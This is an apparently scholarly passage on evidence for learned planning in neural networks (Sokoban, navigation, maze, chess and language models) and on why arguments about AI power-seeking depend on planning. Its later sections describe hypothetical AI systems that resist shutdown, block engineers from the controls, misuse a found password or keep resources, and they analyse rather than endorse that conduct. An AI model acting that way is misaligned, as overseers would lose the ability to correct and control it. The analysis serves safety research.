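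The network normally chooses short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete. To separate speed from length, the researchers gave the network a head start on two routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both were two squares from completion, the agent took the longer one, losing at least 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter one. The choice depended on which route connected first and, when they tied, on which arrived with the stronger value, not on their lengths.

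In ordinary play, the network builds both routes from scratch and the shorter one usually connects first, so the lack of a penalty for length rarely matters. The researchers call this difference from the training reward benign. They also think the critic, a separate value estimate the network uses in training, probably accounts for length by counting the active squares in the path channels, but the process that chooses a route doesn't seem to use that count.

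This matters for the second of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. The DRC predicts where a push will take a box and whether the route will run into a wall, and it abandons routes that fail. This is a crude evaluation of consequences, because it checks whether a plan works without estimating how good it is. A child solving a maze with a pencil does much the same, backing out of dead ends and stopping at the first line that gets through, and most people would say that the child had planned a route.

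The network can be planning even if it only spreads numbers between neighbouring squares according to fixed rules, because value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, does that too. In both cases, the numbers spread in a way that reflects what actions would do, before the agent takes any of them. The DRC therefore meets the three conditions, though its form of evaluation is limited.

Whether the network is also a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicit its objective has to be. Nobody has found a place in the network that holds a score for a whole plan, and a value probe in the 2024 study did not detect one. The aim of getting boxes to targets seems to be built into the filters that start, extend and prune routes. The network is a mesa-optimiser if an objective can take that form, but the evidence is insufficient if it must represent a goal separately and compare plans against it. A network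 with a separate goal might apply the same search to a different goal. Nothing in these studies suggests that the DRC could do that, since its search is made of filters that respond to boxes, targets and walls.

### What remains unexplained

Sokoban is difficult largely because the agent has to move the boxes in the right order, and the explanation is weakest on how the network chooses that order. The path channels account well for how the network finds a route for one box. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another, which it sometimes does before finishing a route in order to save walking. Bush and colleagues' experiments suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at or just after the second layer, but they don't show how. The network's choices also sometimes change for no apparent reason when the researchers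 slightly alter the shape of an obstacle or move the agent by one square.

The three studies are not fully independent either. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three, although the two groups trained their networks separately.

Most of the evidence comes from one puzzle and one architecture, which suit each other unusually well. The DRC's memory is laid out like the board, so it can store planned moves at the squares where they would happen. Its filters combine information from neighbouring squares, which fits a game where each push moves a box to a neighbouring square. The targets are visible from the start, which makes it possible to search backward from them. A network that reads text or controls a robot arm has no such map built into its layers. If it plans, it has to represent future actions in some other way, and researchers would first have to guess what to look for.

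## World models and look-ahead in other networks

Researchers have also looked for world models, goals and look-ahead in networks that navigate houses, play chess and write poetry. Only some of these networks bear directly on model-free training, because others learned from a search program's output or from human-written text.

### Networks that learned from reward

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a goal in computer models of real houses. Each agent received the goal's position relative to its starting point, and measurements of how far it had moved and turned. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Its recurrent network had no map-like layout, so it had no obvious place to store a map.

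In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95 per cent of the time, mostly by following walls. Its paths scored 62.9 for efficiency, on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest path and a failure counts as 0. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46, even when told which way to turn at each wall. Without memory, the agent almost never reached the goal, and longer memory improved its performance up to about a thousand steps.

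To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it at the end of a journey into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such memories. They sent this agent on the same journey. It scored 85, about 13 points more than one that started with an empty memory. It cut out the first agent's detours and crossed floor that the first agent had never walked on. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start, which a record of past moves alone wouldn't readily explain. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory, including some areas the first agent hadn't visited.

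The agent's memory contained information about where it was possible to walk, so it had learned a world model. The evidence that it planned is much weaker. The agent that took the shortcuts was the second one, which had its own training, and nobody has shown that either agent compared routes. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to read the first agent's future positions from its memory, they succeeded about ten steps ahead. At longer range the readings were no better than chance, largely because the agent kept having to turn back. The failure at longer range may have more to do with the agent's blindness than with its network, since it could hardly plan a way around walls it couldn't see.

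The memories of agents with a depth camera yielded a better floor plan than an untrained network's by one measure and a worse one by another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that blindness made the task hard enough to force the agent to build a map, whereas an agent that can see may manage with something simpler. Variety in training also mattered. An agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same between journeys, learned almost perfect shortest paths there but never reached the goal in a new house. By Hubinger and colleagues' argument from variety, training in many houses should favour a general method, but the general method learned here relied heavily on following walls.

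In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) gave their agents either a real observation or a generated one at each step. A second network generated observations from the previous observation and action. They trained both networks together to maximize reward, and did not reward the second network for accuracy. The agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and then balance it. It could still do this when only one observation in ten was real, and it succeeded about half the time when only one in twenty was.

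The researchers then trained new agents entirely inside the world the second network generated and moved them to the real task. Some of them could swing up the real pole, though they balanced it only briefly. This worked best when the second network came from an agent that had rarely seen the real world. Agents that saw the real world frequently didn't need predictions, so their second networks never learned to make them.

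Prediction can therefore arise as a by-product of learning from reward, although the designers had provided for it by adding a network whose output took the form of an observation and went straight to the policy. The agent had a world model but did not plan with it, because it used its predictions only to estimate the current observation and not to try out different actions. Such a model may also be inaccurate. Freeman and colleagues point out that a controller designed for the wrong physics is often good enough to keep an upright pole balanced in the real world. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent's model is accurate.

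A third network has a goal that researchers can move. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Another group had trained the network with a policy-gradient method to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

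Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. At the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, this changed the network's most probable move in 40 per cent of cases if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent if the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent towards a part of the maze that the researchers had chosen. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find.

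The channels are a goal representation, because they hold the position of a target and changing them changes where the agent goes. The DRC, by contrast, has a search process but no separate goal that anyone has managed to replace. Mini and colleagues did not look for routes in the maze network's activations, so their experiments don't show how it finds its way to a target. It may well do something like value iteration, since it has to work out which branch leads there.

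One of their results fits a simple rule better than it fits planning. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go for the cheese, even after they controlled for the number of steps. That distance would affect a network that reacts to cheese nearby in the picture, but not a planner trying to save steps.

### Chess networks that learned from search

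The most detailed evidence of look-ahead outside Sokoban comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program in which a network suggests moves and a tree search explores them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could guess that it represents a future move in the activations for the squares involved.

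They needed positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the rook move. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept those that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela could not, which left about 22,500.

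The researchers slightly altered each puzzle's position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

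Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route the information takes. A transformer's *attention heads* move information between positions in its input, which in Leela are squares. One of Leela's 360 heads often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single link did at least as much damage as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent, far more than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads link squares that a particular kind of piece can move between. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move, they did at least that much damage in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. A probe could read the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

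This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move to choose the present one. However, Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 positions with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. An agent that weighs two plans should respond this way when one starts to look worse.

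Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, the player's own fourth, although probes predicted that move with low accuracy. The same attention head that linked the third move to the first also carried information from the fifth and seventh. The head's importance depended on which moves landed on the same squares and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to reuse some components for different moves, but it also seems to depend more on the type of position than a textbook search would.

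Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Using the same difficulty requirements for both groups, the researchers selected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared in the forgotten puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker.

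Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Because heuristics sometimes override Leela's look-ahead, finding a planning mechanism in a network isn't enough to predict that it will act on its plans.

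*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing an apparently irrelevant white pawn raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues trace the low initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defence.

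They also compared what the network relied on for its top two moves in each position. They broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "this square is under attack by a bishop". On average, only about 7 per cent of the features that mattered most for either move mattered for both. The network appears to assess moves in parallel, using largely separate mechanisms. It could be comparing plans, but a large collection of pattern detectors, each tied to a certain kind of move, might produce similar results.

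### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, show how much skill a network can learn from a search program. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained transformers to predict the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in all, then had the networks play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. Memorisation can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

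On 10,000 puzzles, where a program had to find every move of the solution, the results were as follows:

| Program | Tree search during play | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | No | 56.1% |
| Leela's policy network | No | 88.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 95.6% |
| Leela | Yes | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, the source of the training data | Yes | 99.8% |

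Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine their networks' activations, so it isn't clear whether the networks search internally, just as it isn't clear for Jones's Hex-playing networks. In smaller tests, networks with 8 or 16 layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2 or 4, and 32 layers brought no further gain. This would be expected if the network needed several steps of calculation, but those steps don't have to involve comparing lines of play.

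The network could also fail to win games in which it was far ahead. Several moves could then have a predicted chance of winning close to 100 per cent, and the network didn't carry a plan over from one move to the next. It could therefore start towards one checkmate, switch to another, and end up with a draw. The DRC, by contrast, keeps its plan in memory between moves.

These chess networks show that a network can play extremely well without running a tree search, and Leela shows that a network's weights can implement look-ahead. They don't show that model-free training would produce look-ahead. Like the Hex networks, Leela's policy network learns from self-play with tree search, by matching the share of the search spent on each move. The engineers therefore supplied both an exact model, the rules of chess, and a planner that used it.

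A chess player that learns only from reward has to try a sacrifice, follow it up correctly and win before training makes that sacrifice more likely. A tree search can try the sacrifice and the replies in simulation, and the network then learns directly that the move is good. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its search went to the right move.

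Still, the search results used to train Leela rated only the first move of each line, so the network wasn't copying written-out searches. It developed some form of look-ahead during ordinary training because that helped it match the results. The chess studies don't show whether training on reward alone can produce look-ahead, and the DRC remains the best evidence that it can.

### Planning ahead in text

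A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. People often plan what they write. Someone who composes a rhyming couplet may choose the last word before the rest of the line. So a language model, like Leela, learns from the products of planning done elsewhere. (Chat models usually also have some later training by reinforcement, which makes it harder to say where an ability came from.)

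The best-known experiment is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for an unrelated word, the model often wrote a sensible line leading up to that word.

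The plan here is a target word, so it is more like the position of the cheese in the maze network than the DRC's routes. The model had more than one candidate word and adjusted the words leading up to the one it used. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted where each candidate would lead and chose on that basis, which is Bush and colleagues' second condition.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines planning by two conditions, and this case meets both. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a certain later word or idea, and the same representation must shape the text leading up to that word or idea. For example, a model may write "an" instead of "a" because it is about to write "accountant". Models with 4 to 8 billion weights had the beginnings of this mechanism, and the largest, with 14 billion, did better. When writing couplets, the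 models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Other measurements also suggest that language models mostly plan over short distances:

- *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes on models that were writing out their reasoning. Their activations mainly supported the next step and held little about the overall course of the argument, which the paper calls a "myopic planning horizon".
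- *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested how well activations predicted later items in a sequence that the model was generating at random. The predictions became much worse with distance, but improved as the context grew longer.
- Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that the horizon depended on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to use.

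These results are compatible if models look only as far ahead as a task usually requires. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires anticipating the next word, while writing a rhyme requires looking ahead to the end of the line. When a model writes out an argument, each step becomes part of the input for the next, so its activations may not need to represent the whole argument in advance.

As in Sokoban, though, a plan that a probe can read from a network may have no effect on the output. If a text is repetitive, a probe can sometimes predict what comes next from the beginning alone. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore combines probes with interventions to find where in a language model this information affects the output.

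### Look-ahead or many separate heuristics

All of these results could instead be explained by a very large number of narrow rules, learned in training, whose combined effect resembles a general method. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and others (2025), who found that language models can do arithmetic this way. To add 47 and 36, one rule might narrow the answer to between 80 and 90, and another might restrict it to numbers ending in 3. Together they give 83 without using the method taught in school.

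The same could be true of chess. Suppose Leela had a rule for the earlier puzzle: "Put the knight on g6 if a pawn must capture it, the black king can't escape, and a rook can reach h4." The rule uses information from h4, so disrupting that square would make Leela less likely to move the knight. A probe might well recover the rook move from the activations, because the rule applies only when that move is available. Much of Jenner and colleagues' evidence would therefore look the same whether the network worked through the moves or recognised the pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

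Cruz found that one attention head does the same job for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which is harder to explain if the network uses a set of completely separate rules. But the head works much better with some arrangements of squares than with others, which a fully general search wouldn't explain. The most likely explanation is between these two, with the network using reusable pieces of look-ahead for familiar kinds of tactics.

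Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, and one version of this test could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could change how the knight moves and retrain the network only to recognise which squares a knight can now reach, with no examples of tactics. If its look-ahead relies on a shared model of how pieces move, the network should soon find some combinations that use the new knight move two or three turns later. If it relies on separate rules for familiar patterns, it would have to learn those combinations one by one. Researchers would also need to check that the retraining changed the part of the network that look-ahead uses. Otherwise, a failure might mean only that the new knowledge was stored elsewhere.

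The equivalent test for language models is to change the intended ending in unfamiliar kinds of text and see whether the model revises the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers a definition meant to make claims of planning falsifiable. It distinguishes planning from improvisation, in which the model generates each token without foresight. A stricter test would give the model two possible endings, change the predicted consequences of one, and check whether the model switches to the other.

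Neither test would show whether reward alone can produce look-ahead in chess. To find out, researchers could train two copies of Leela's network, one on the results of tree search and the other only on whether it won its games, with no search at any stage. The second copy would probably need far more games to reach the same strength. If Jenner and colleagues' interventions then had the same effects in both copies, and the second also passed the test with the new knight move, model-free training would have produced look-ahead in a game much more complicated than Sokoban.

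## Why the argument for instrumental goals relies on planning

Planning alone doesn't make a system seek power. The DRC learned to plan routes for boxes, but nobody expects it to resist being switched off. The argument that advanced AI will seek power relies on planning together with other assumptions, and it is much weaker if an agent follows learned heuristics instead of planning.

### From useful to pursued

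In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, which contains both claims that Thorstad separates. The first is that certain achievements would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The second is that a broad range of intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

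Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual list of such instrumental goals:

- staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal
- keeping its present goal, since an agent with a new goal would stop working towards the old one
- improving its own thinking
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Bostrom's second claim, a prediction about behaviour, doesn't follow from his first, which is about the world. A moth would live longer if it avoided candles, but it flies into them anyway because nothing in the moth predicts what the flame will do. For an agent to pursue something because it is useful, the usefulness has to affect what the agent does. Planning is the most obvious way for that to happen.

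### Carlsmith's argument step by step

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

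A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner without strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. The DRC also plans without strategic awareness, since its filters encode what happens when it pushes a box but nothing about the computer it runs on.

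Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but a flaw in its objective makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm without any power-seeking. Suppose, though, that the system also plans and is strategically aware. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The system compares possible actions by predicting how much electricity town A will receive.
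2. Its model of the world includes the engineers, who will take over the controls if they notice that town B has no power.
3. It predicts that town A will get less electricity if the engineers take over.
4. A plan that keeps the engineers away from the controls therefore scores higher than one that lets them in.
5. The system chooses that plan, unless its objective also counts against such plans or its planning never considers them.

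The system starts to favor gaining power at step 4, through the same calculation it uses for everything else, even though nobody gave it a desire for power. Without the first step, it has no reason to respond to what the engineers do, and without the second, it can't take into account that they matter. Advanced capability doesn't change the system's reason for seeking power, but it determines how dangerous the plan is, because a system that plans badly is easy to stop.

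Carlsmith presents this as an empirical prediction about what to expect by default, and allows for exceptions. His definition of planning is also fairly loose. A system doesn't need an explicit objective function, doesn't have to plan in every situation, and can use any internal mechanism that is close enough to planning for the same predictions to hold. He points out that all complex thought consists of simpler steps, so a system made of if-then rules may still be planning.

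Because "planning" is defined loosely, someone could use a weak sense of the word to argue that future systems will plan, and then a strong sense to predict that they will seek power. Carlsmith lists this among the most likely ways for the argument to mislead. A network that looks a few moves ahead on familiar tasks plans in the weak sense. But the prediction about the grid depends on a system that will apply its model of the engineers to a problem it has never faced.

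### The argument without planning

In a footnote to the definition of planning, Carlsmith considers dropping words like "agency" and "objective" and talking only about how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. In a later footnote, he restates the argument in those terms. If a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complicated circumstances, and its behaviour can be expected to carry over to a new circumstance where power would help bring about that outcome, then the system will probably seek power.

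The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the system's behaviour will carry over to new circumstances. If the system plans, this can be explained, because the calculation that produced its earlier successes also leads it to seek power when the facts change. There is no such explanation for a collection of heuristics. It may have succeeded in every earlier circumstance because each one contained a cue that triggered a suitable rule, and the new circumstance may contain no cue for seeking power.

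Carlsmith adds that the case is weaker still if training rewarded the system for getting results without visibly seeking power. He therefore thinks the argument is strongest when it includes an expectation that something like planning will develop. He also suggests that the two versions may not be fully separate, because the ability to bring about an outcome in enough different circumstances might require something like planning.

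### Power as a means, a habit or an end

An agent can come to seek power in at least three ways. It may predict that power will help with something else. Training may have reinforced the actions that gain power, so that they became a habit. Or the agent may value power for its own sake, a possibility Carlsmith mentions and sets aside.

Suppose that a company trains a system to analyse data. During training, the system could fill in a form to get extra computers, and doing so nearly always sped up the work and led to more reward. By the end of training it fills in the form routinely. Only new situations would show why:

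| New situation | Planned as a means | Reinforced as a habit | Valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computers wouldn't speed up the job | Doesn't ask for them | Asks anyway | Asks anyway |
| The form is gone, but the system finds a manager's password that would unlock more computers | Uses the password if it predicts that the benefit outweighs the risk | Does nothing, because no form triggers the habit | Uses the password even if no job needs it |
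| The work is finished and the company wants the computers back | Returns them unless it predicts a later use | Does whatever training rewarded at this point | Looks for a way to keep them |

The last column assumes that the system can also plan. A system that valued computers but couldn't plan wouldn't know what to do with the password. An agent that values power can pursue it through planning or habit, because what an agent values is separate from how it chooses actions. The most worrying combination is probably an agent that values power for its own sake and plans how to get it, because it will take opportunities it never met in training and won't stop when it has enough power for the job.

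A habit can still do damage. A trading program that buys whenever prices dip might build up an enormous position without any plan to dominate the market. But ordinary testing tends to reveal a habit, since familiar cues trigger it, and removing the cue will usually stop it. A planner may behave well in every test and seek power only when doing so would advance its goals.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents kept collecting keys even when most of them had no box to open. An agent that planned to open boxes and understood the change would have stopped collecting once it had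 enough. The agents may have come to value keys, or they may have had a habit of picking them up, and the number of keys they collected can't show which.

Carlsmith's example of resource-seeking in a trained system is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects, yet the hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks and lock away the ramps that seekers could use to climb over. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning these agents did. The hiders might have predicted what a seeker would do with a ramp. But hiders that happened to lock a ramp would also have stayed hidden more often, and ordinary reinforcement would have strengthened that action. Giving them a ladder,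 which they had never seen, would help distinguish these explanations, provided they had some other way to learn what ladders do.

### Goals inside a model-free policy

Ngo and colleagues make planning an explicit part of their argument. They describe a policy as planning towards *internally represented goals* if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes that the policy favours. In some model-based agents, the predictions and the goals are easy to identify. PlaNet, for example, has one learned model that predicts the next state and another that predicts reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted reward. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes, those outcomes are the agent's goals.

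A model-free policy has no such labelled parts. Ngo et al. argue that it could still plan towards goals if its weights and activations came to implicitly represent outcomes, predictions and plans. They cite Sokoban agents (Guez et al.), blind navigation agents (Wijmans et al.) and work on learned prediction (Freeman et al.) as evidence that these representations can arise.

Each of these networks has only some of the elements, and nobody has yet found a model-free network with a general search process and a separate goal that could be swapped for another. Ngo and colleagues don't need such a network to exist already. They expect planning towards goals to become much more common, partly because planning makes good use of limited data.

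For power-seeking, Ngo and colleagues add the condition that the goals must have a broad scope, applying over long periods or to situations unlike those in training. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee has a reason to survive only until it has done so. They think broad goals could arise when a policy learns a concept that carries over to new cases. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A system might similarly extend a goal to longer tasks than any it trained on.

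According to Ngo and colleagues, training could also turn an instrumental goal into a final one. Many real tasks require resources, so acquiring them is correlated with reward across many tasks, and training may reinforce it as a goal in its own right. An agent could then come to value power for itself without first working out that power is useful.

### Better planning as the common instrumental goal

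In the forum post *P₂B*, Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo connect planning to instrumental goals even more closely. They propose that all the familiar instrumental goals are versions of a single one, which is to bring about more or better planning towards the agent's goal. (The title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better", an acronym that contains itself.) An agent can do this in three ways:

- It can make a planner better at planning, for example with more information or faster algorithms.
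- It can give a planner better options, for example with more money or a better location.
- It can increase the number of planners that share its goal, for example by recruiting helpers or building successors.

When an agent can't reach its goal with one obvious action, it leaves the problem to its future self and puts that future self in a better position to solve it. Staying alive keeps one planner with the agent's goal in existence, and resisting changes to the goal keeps that planner working toward it. Even looking up from a phone while walking through a building is an example, because a moment later the person knows where the door handle is and can plan how to grab it.

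This helps explain why planners in particular would seek power, since a planner that notices a weakness in its own planning can try to fix it. Kumar and Kokotajlo concede, however, that their claim is close to true by definition, because they define planning broadly enough to include carrying out the plan and using heuristics that give similar results. One commenter objected that resources could just as well be the fundamental goal, with better planning as a way to use them.

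A more serious objection, from another comment, is that an agent could in principle have a perfect policy stored as a giant table. It would only look up actions, so it couldn't improve its planning, but the best action would still often be to stay alive and gather resources. Somebody replied that, by the post's definition, a table that acts like a planner is a planner. That reply is consistent with the definition, but it ignores the distinction that matters for model-free agents, between agents that compare consequences and those that, like the table, don't.

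### Planning without seeking power

A navigation app plans thousands of routes a day, but it can't plan to take over a traffic control centre, because its model contains only roads and travel times and its search considers only turns. Carlsmith's argument doesn't apply to the app, which lacks strategic awareness, one of his three properties. The outcome is harder to predict for a system that has a rich model of the world, plans very well, and simply does as people ask.

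The forum essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* separates two assumptions that such arguments often combine. The *Planning Assumption* is that training will by default produce policies that plan to achieve the outcomes ranked highest by their internally represented preferences. The *Preference Assumption* is that these preferences will concern the world after the training episode ends and will stay much the same across contexts. The essay grants that capable systems will have goals in some sense and do some planning, but expresses doubt that training will give them lasting preferences.

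The essay's main example is a helpful assistant. Someone asks the assistant to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday, and it sets reminders and picks a sensible hour. Someone else asks it to investigate a scientific question. Each request gives the assistant a goal, and the goal about the meeting extends beyond the conversation. But the assistant doesn't work towards the same outcome on every occasion. It consistently chooses plans that do what was asked in a helpful and harmless way. According to the essay, lasting preferences would add nothing to performance in training and might compete with the task in hand, so training is unlikely to produce them.

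The essay also distinguishes weak from strong instrumental convergence. In the weak form, a step would raise an agent's chances of getting something it wants. In the strong form, the step is also best in light of everything the agent values. A sprinter who wants a gold medal would be more likely to win if the other runners fell ill, but wouldn't poison them. According to the essay, the usual arguments support only the weak form.

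One of several readers who replied to the essay argued that a goal doesn't have to be built in to be dangerous. A typo in a page of instructions could give one copy of an AI a harmful goal, and that copy could hack into other computers and give new copies the same page. The reader added that an AI that can hack can extend an episode indefinitely, or build a second AI that carries the goal on. These scenarios show that a capable planner can be dangerous with only temporary goals. But they start from an accident, and the essay argues against the idea that takeover is the default result of training.

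A second commenter asked whether harmlessness isn't itself a lasting preference about outcomes, namely that nobody comes to harm. The essay's author answered that harmlessness might filter the plans the assistant considers without giving it the goal of a harmless world. The commenter doubted that filtering out harmful plans differs in any important way from preferring a world without harm.

An assistant with a filter won't harm anyone, but it has no reason to prevent harm that other people cause. An assistant that prefers a world without harm does have a reason to prevent that harm, and more power would help it do so. The two could therefore differ greatly in how much they seek power.

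Carlsmith considers a similar possibility in which a system has the wrong objective but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might well reinforce this, since developers will penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. Carlsmith would regard this as great news but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to ignore one kind of useful action even when its model of the world predicts that the action would work. He doubts that people's failure to consider murder when they make plans shows that such a blind spot is easy to produce, because murder rarely serves people's goals, and he would expect them to consider it much more often if it did.

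Short-term goals are another possible safeguard. Carlsmith agrees that a system with little time has less to gain from accumulating power, though a very capable system could still do a lot of harm quickly. He also doesn't think most people's lack of interest in power counts against instrumental convergence. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, because it would take too much effort for too small a chance of success, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. In Carlsmith's view, whether a planner seeks power depends on its abilities, goals and circumstances together.

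### Power-seeking without planning

Turner and colleagues prove theorems that support the objection about the giant table. The theorems apply to *optimal policies*, meaning policies that collect as much reward as possible, however the agent computes them. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position roughly by how much reward an agent could get from there on average, over a wide range of possible reward functions. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to positions with more power than the alternatives do.

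Suppose that a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a station that switches it off for good. The right door leads to a corridor with a kitchen at one end and a workshop at the other, and the robot will stay in whichever room it enters. It cares only about the reward it receives in the long run. Nobody has told us what the three end states are worth to it, so their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. If the draws happen to be 0, 5 and 10, there are six equally likely ways to assign them:

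| Switched off | Kitchen | Workshop | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The right door is best in four of the six cases. The actual reward values don't matter, because each room is equally likely to have the highest reward and two of the three rooms are on the right. With 999 rooms on the right, that door would be best 99.9 per cent of the time. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because being off is a single end state and staying on leaves many others open.

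The result depends on several assumptions, including that the agent looks far enough ahead. If the robot cared only about the reward for its next state, it would compare the switch-off station with the corridor, and each would have the higher reward in half of the assignments. The result also assumes that all the assignments count equally, whereas engineers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

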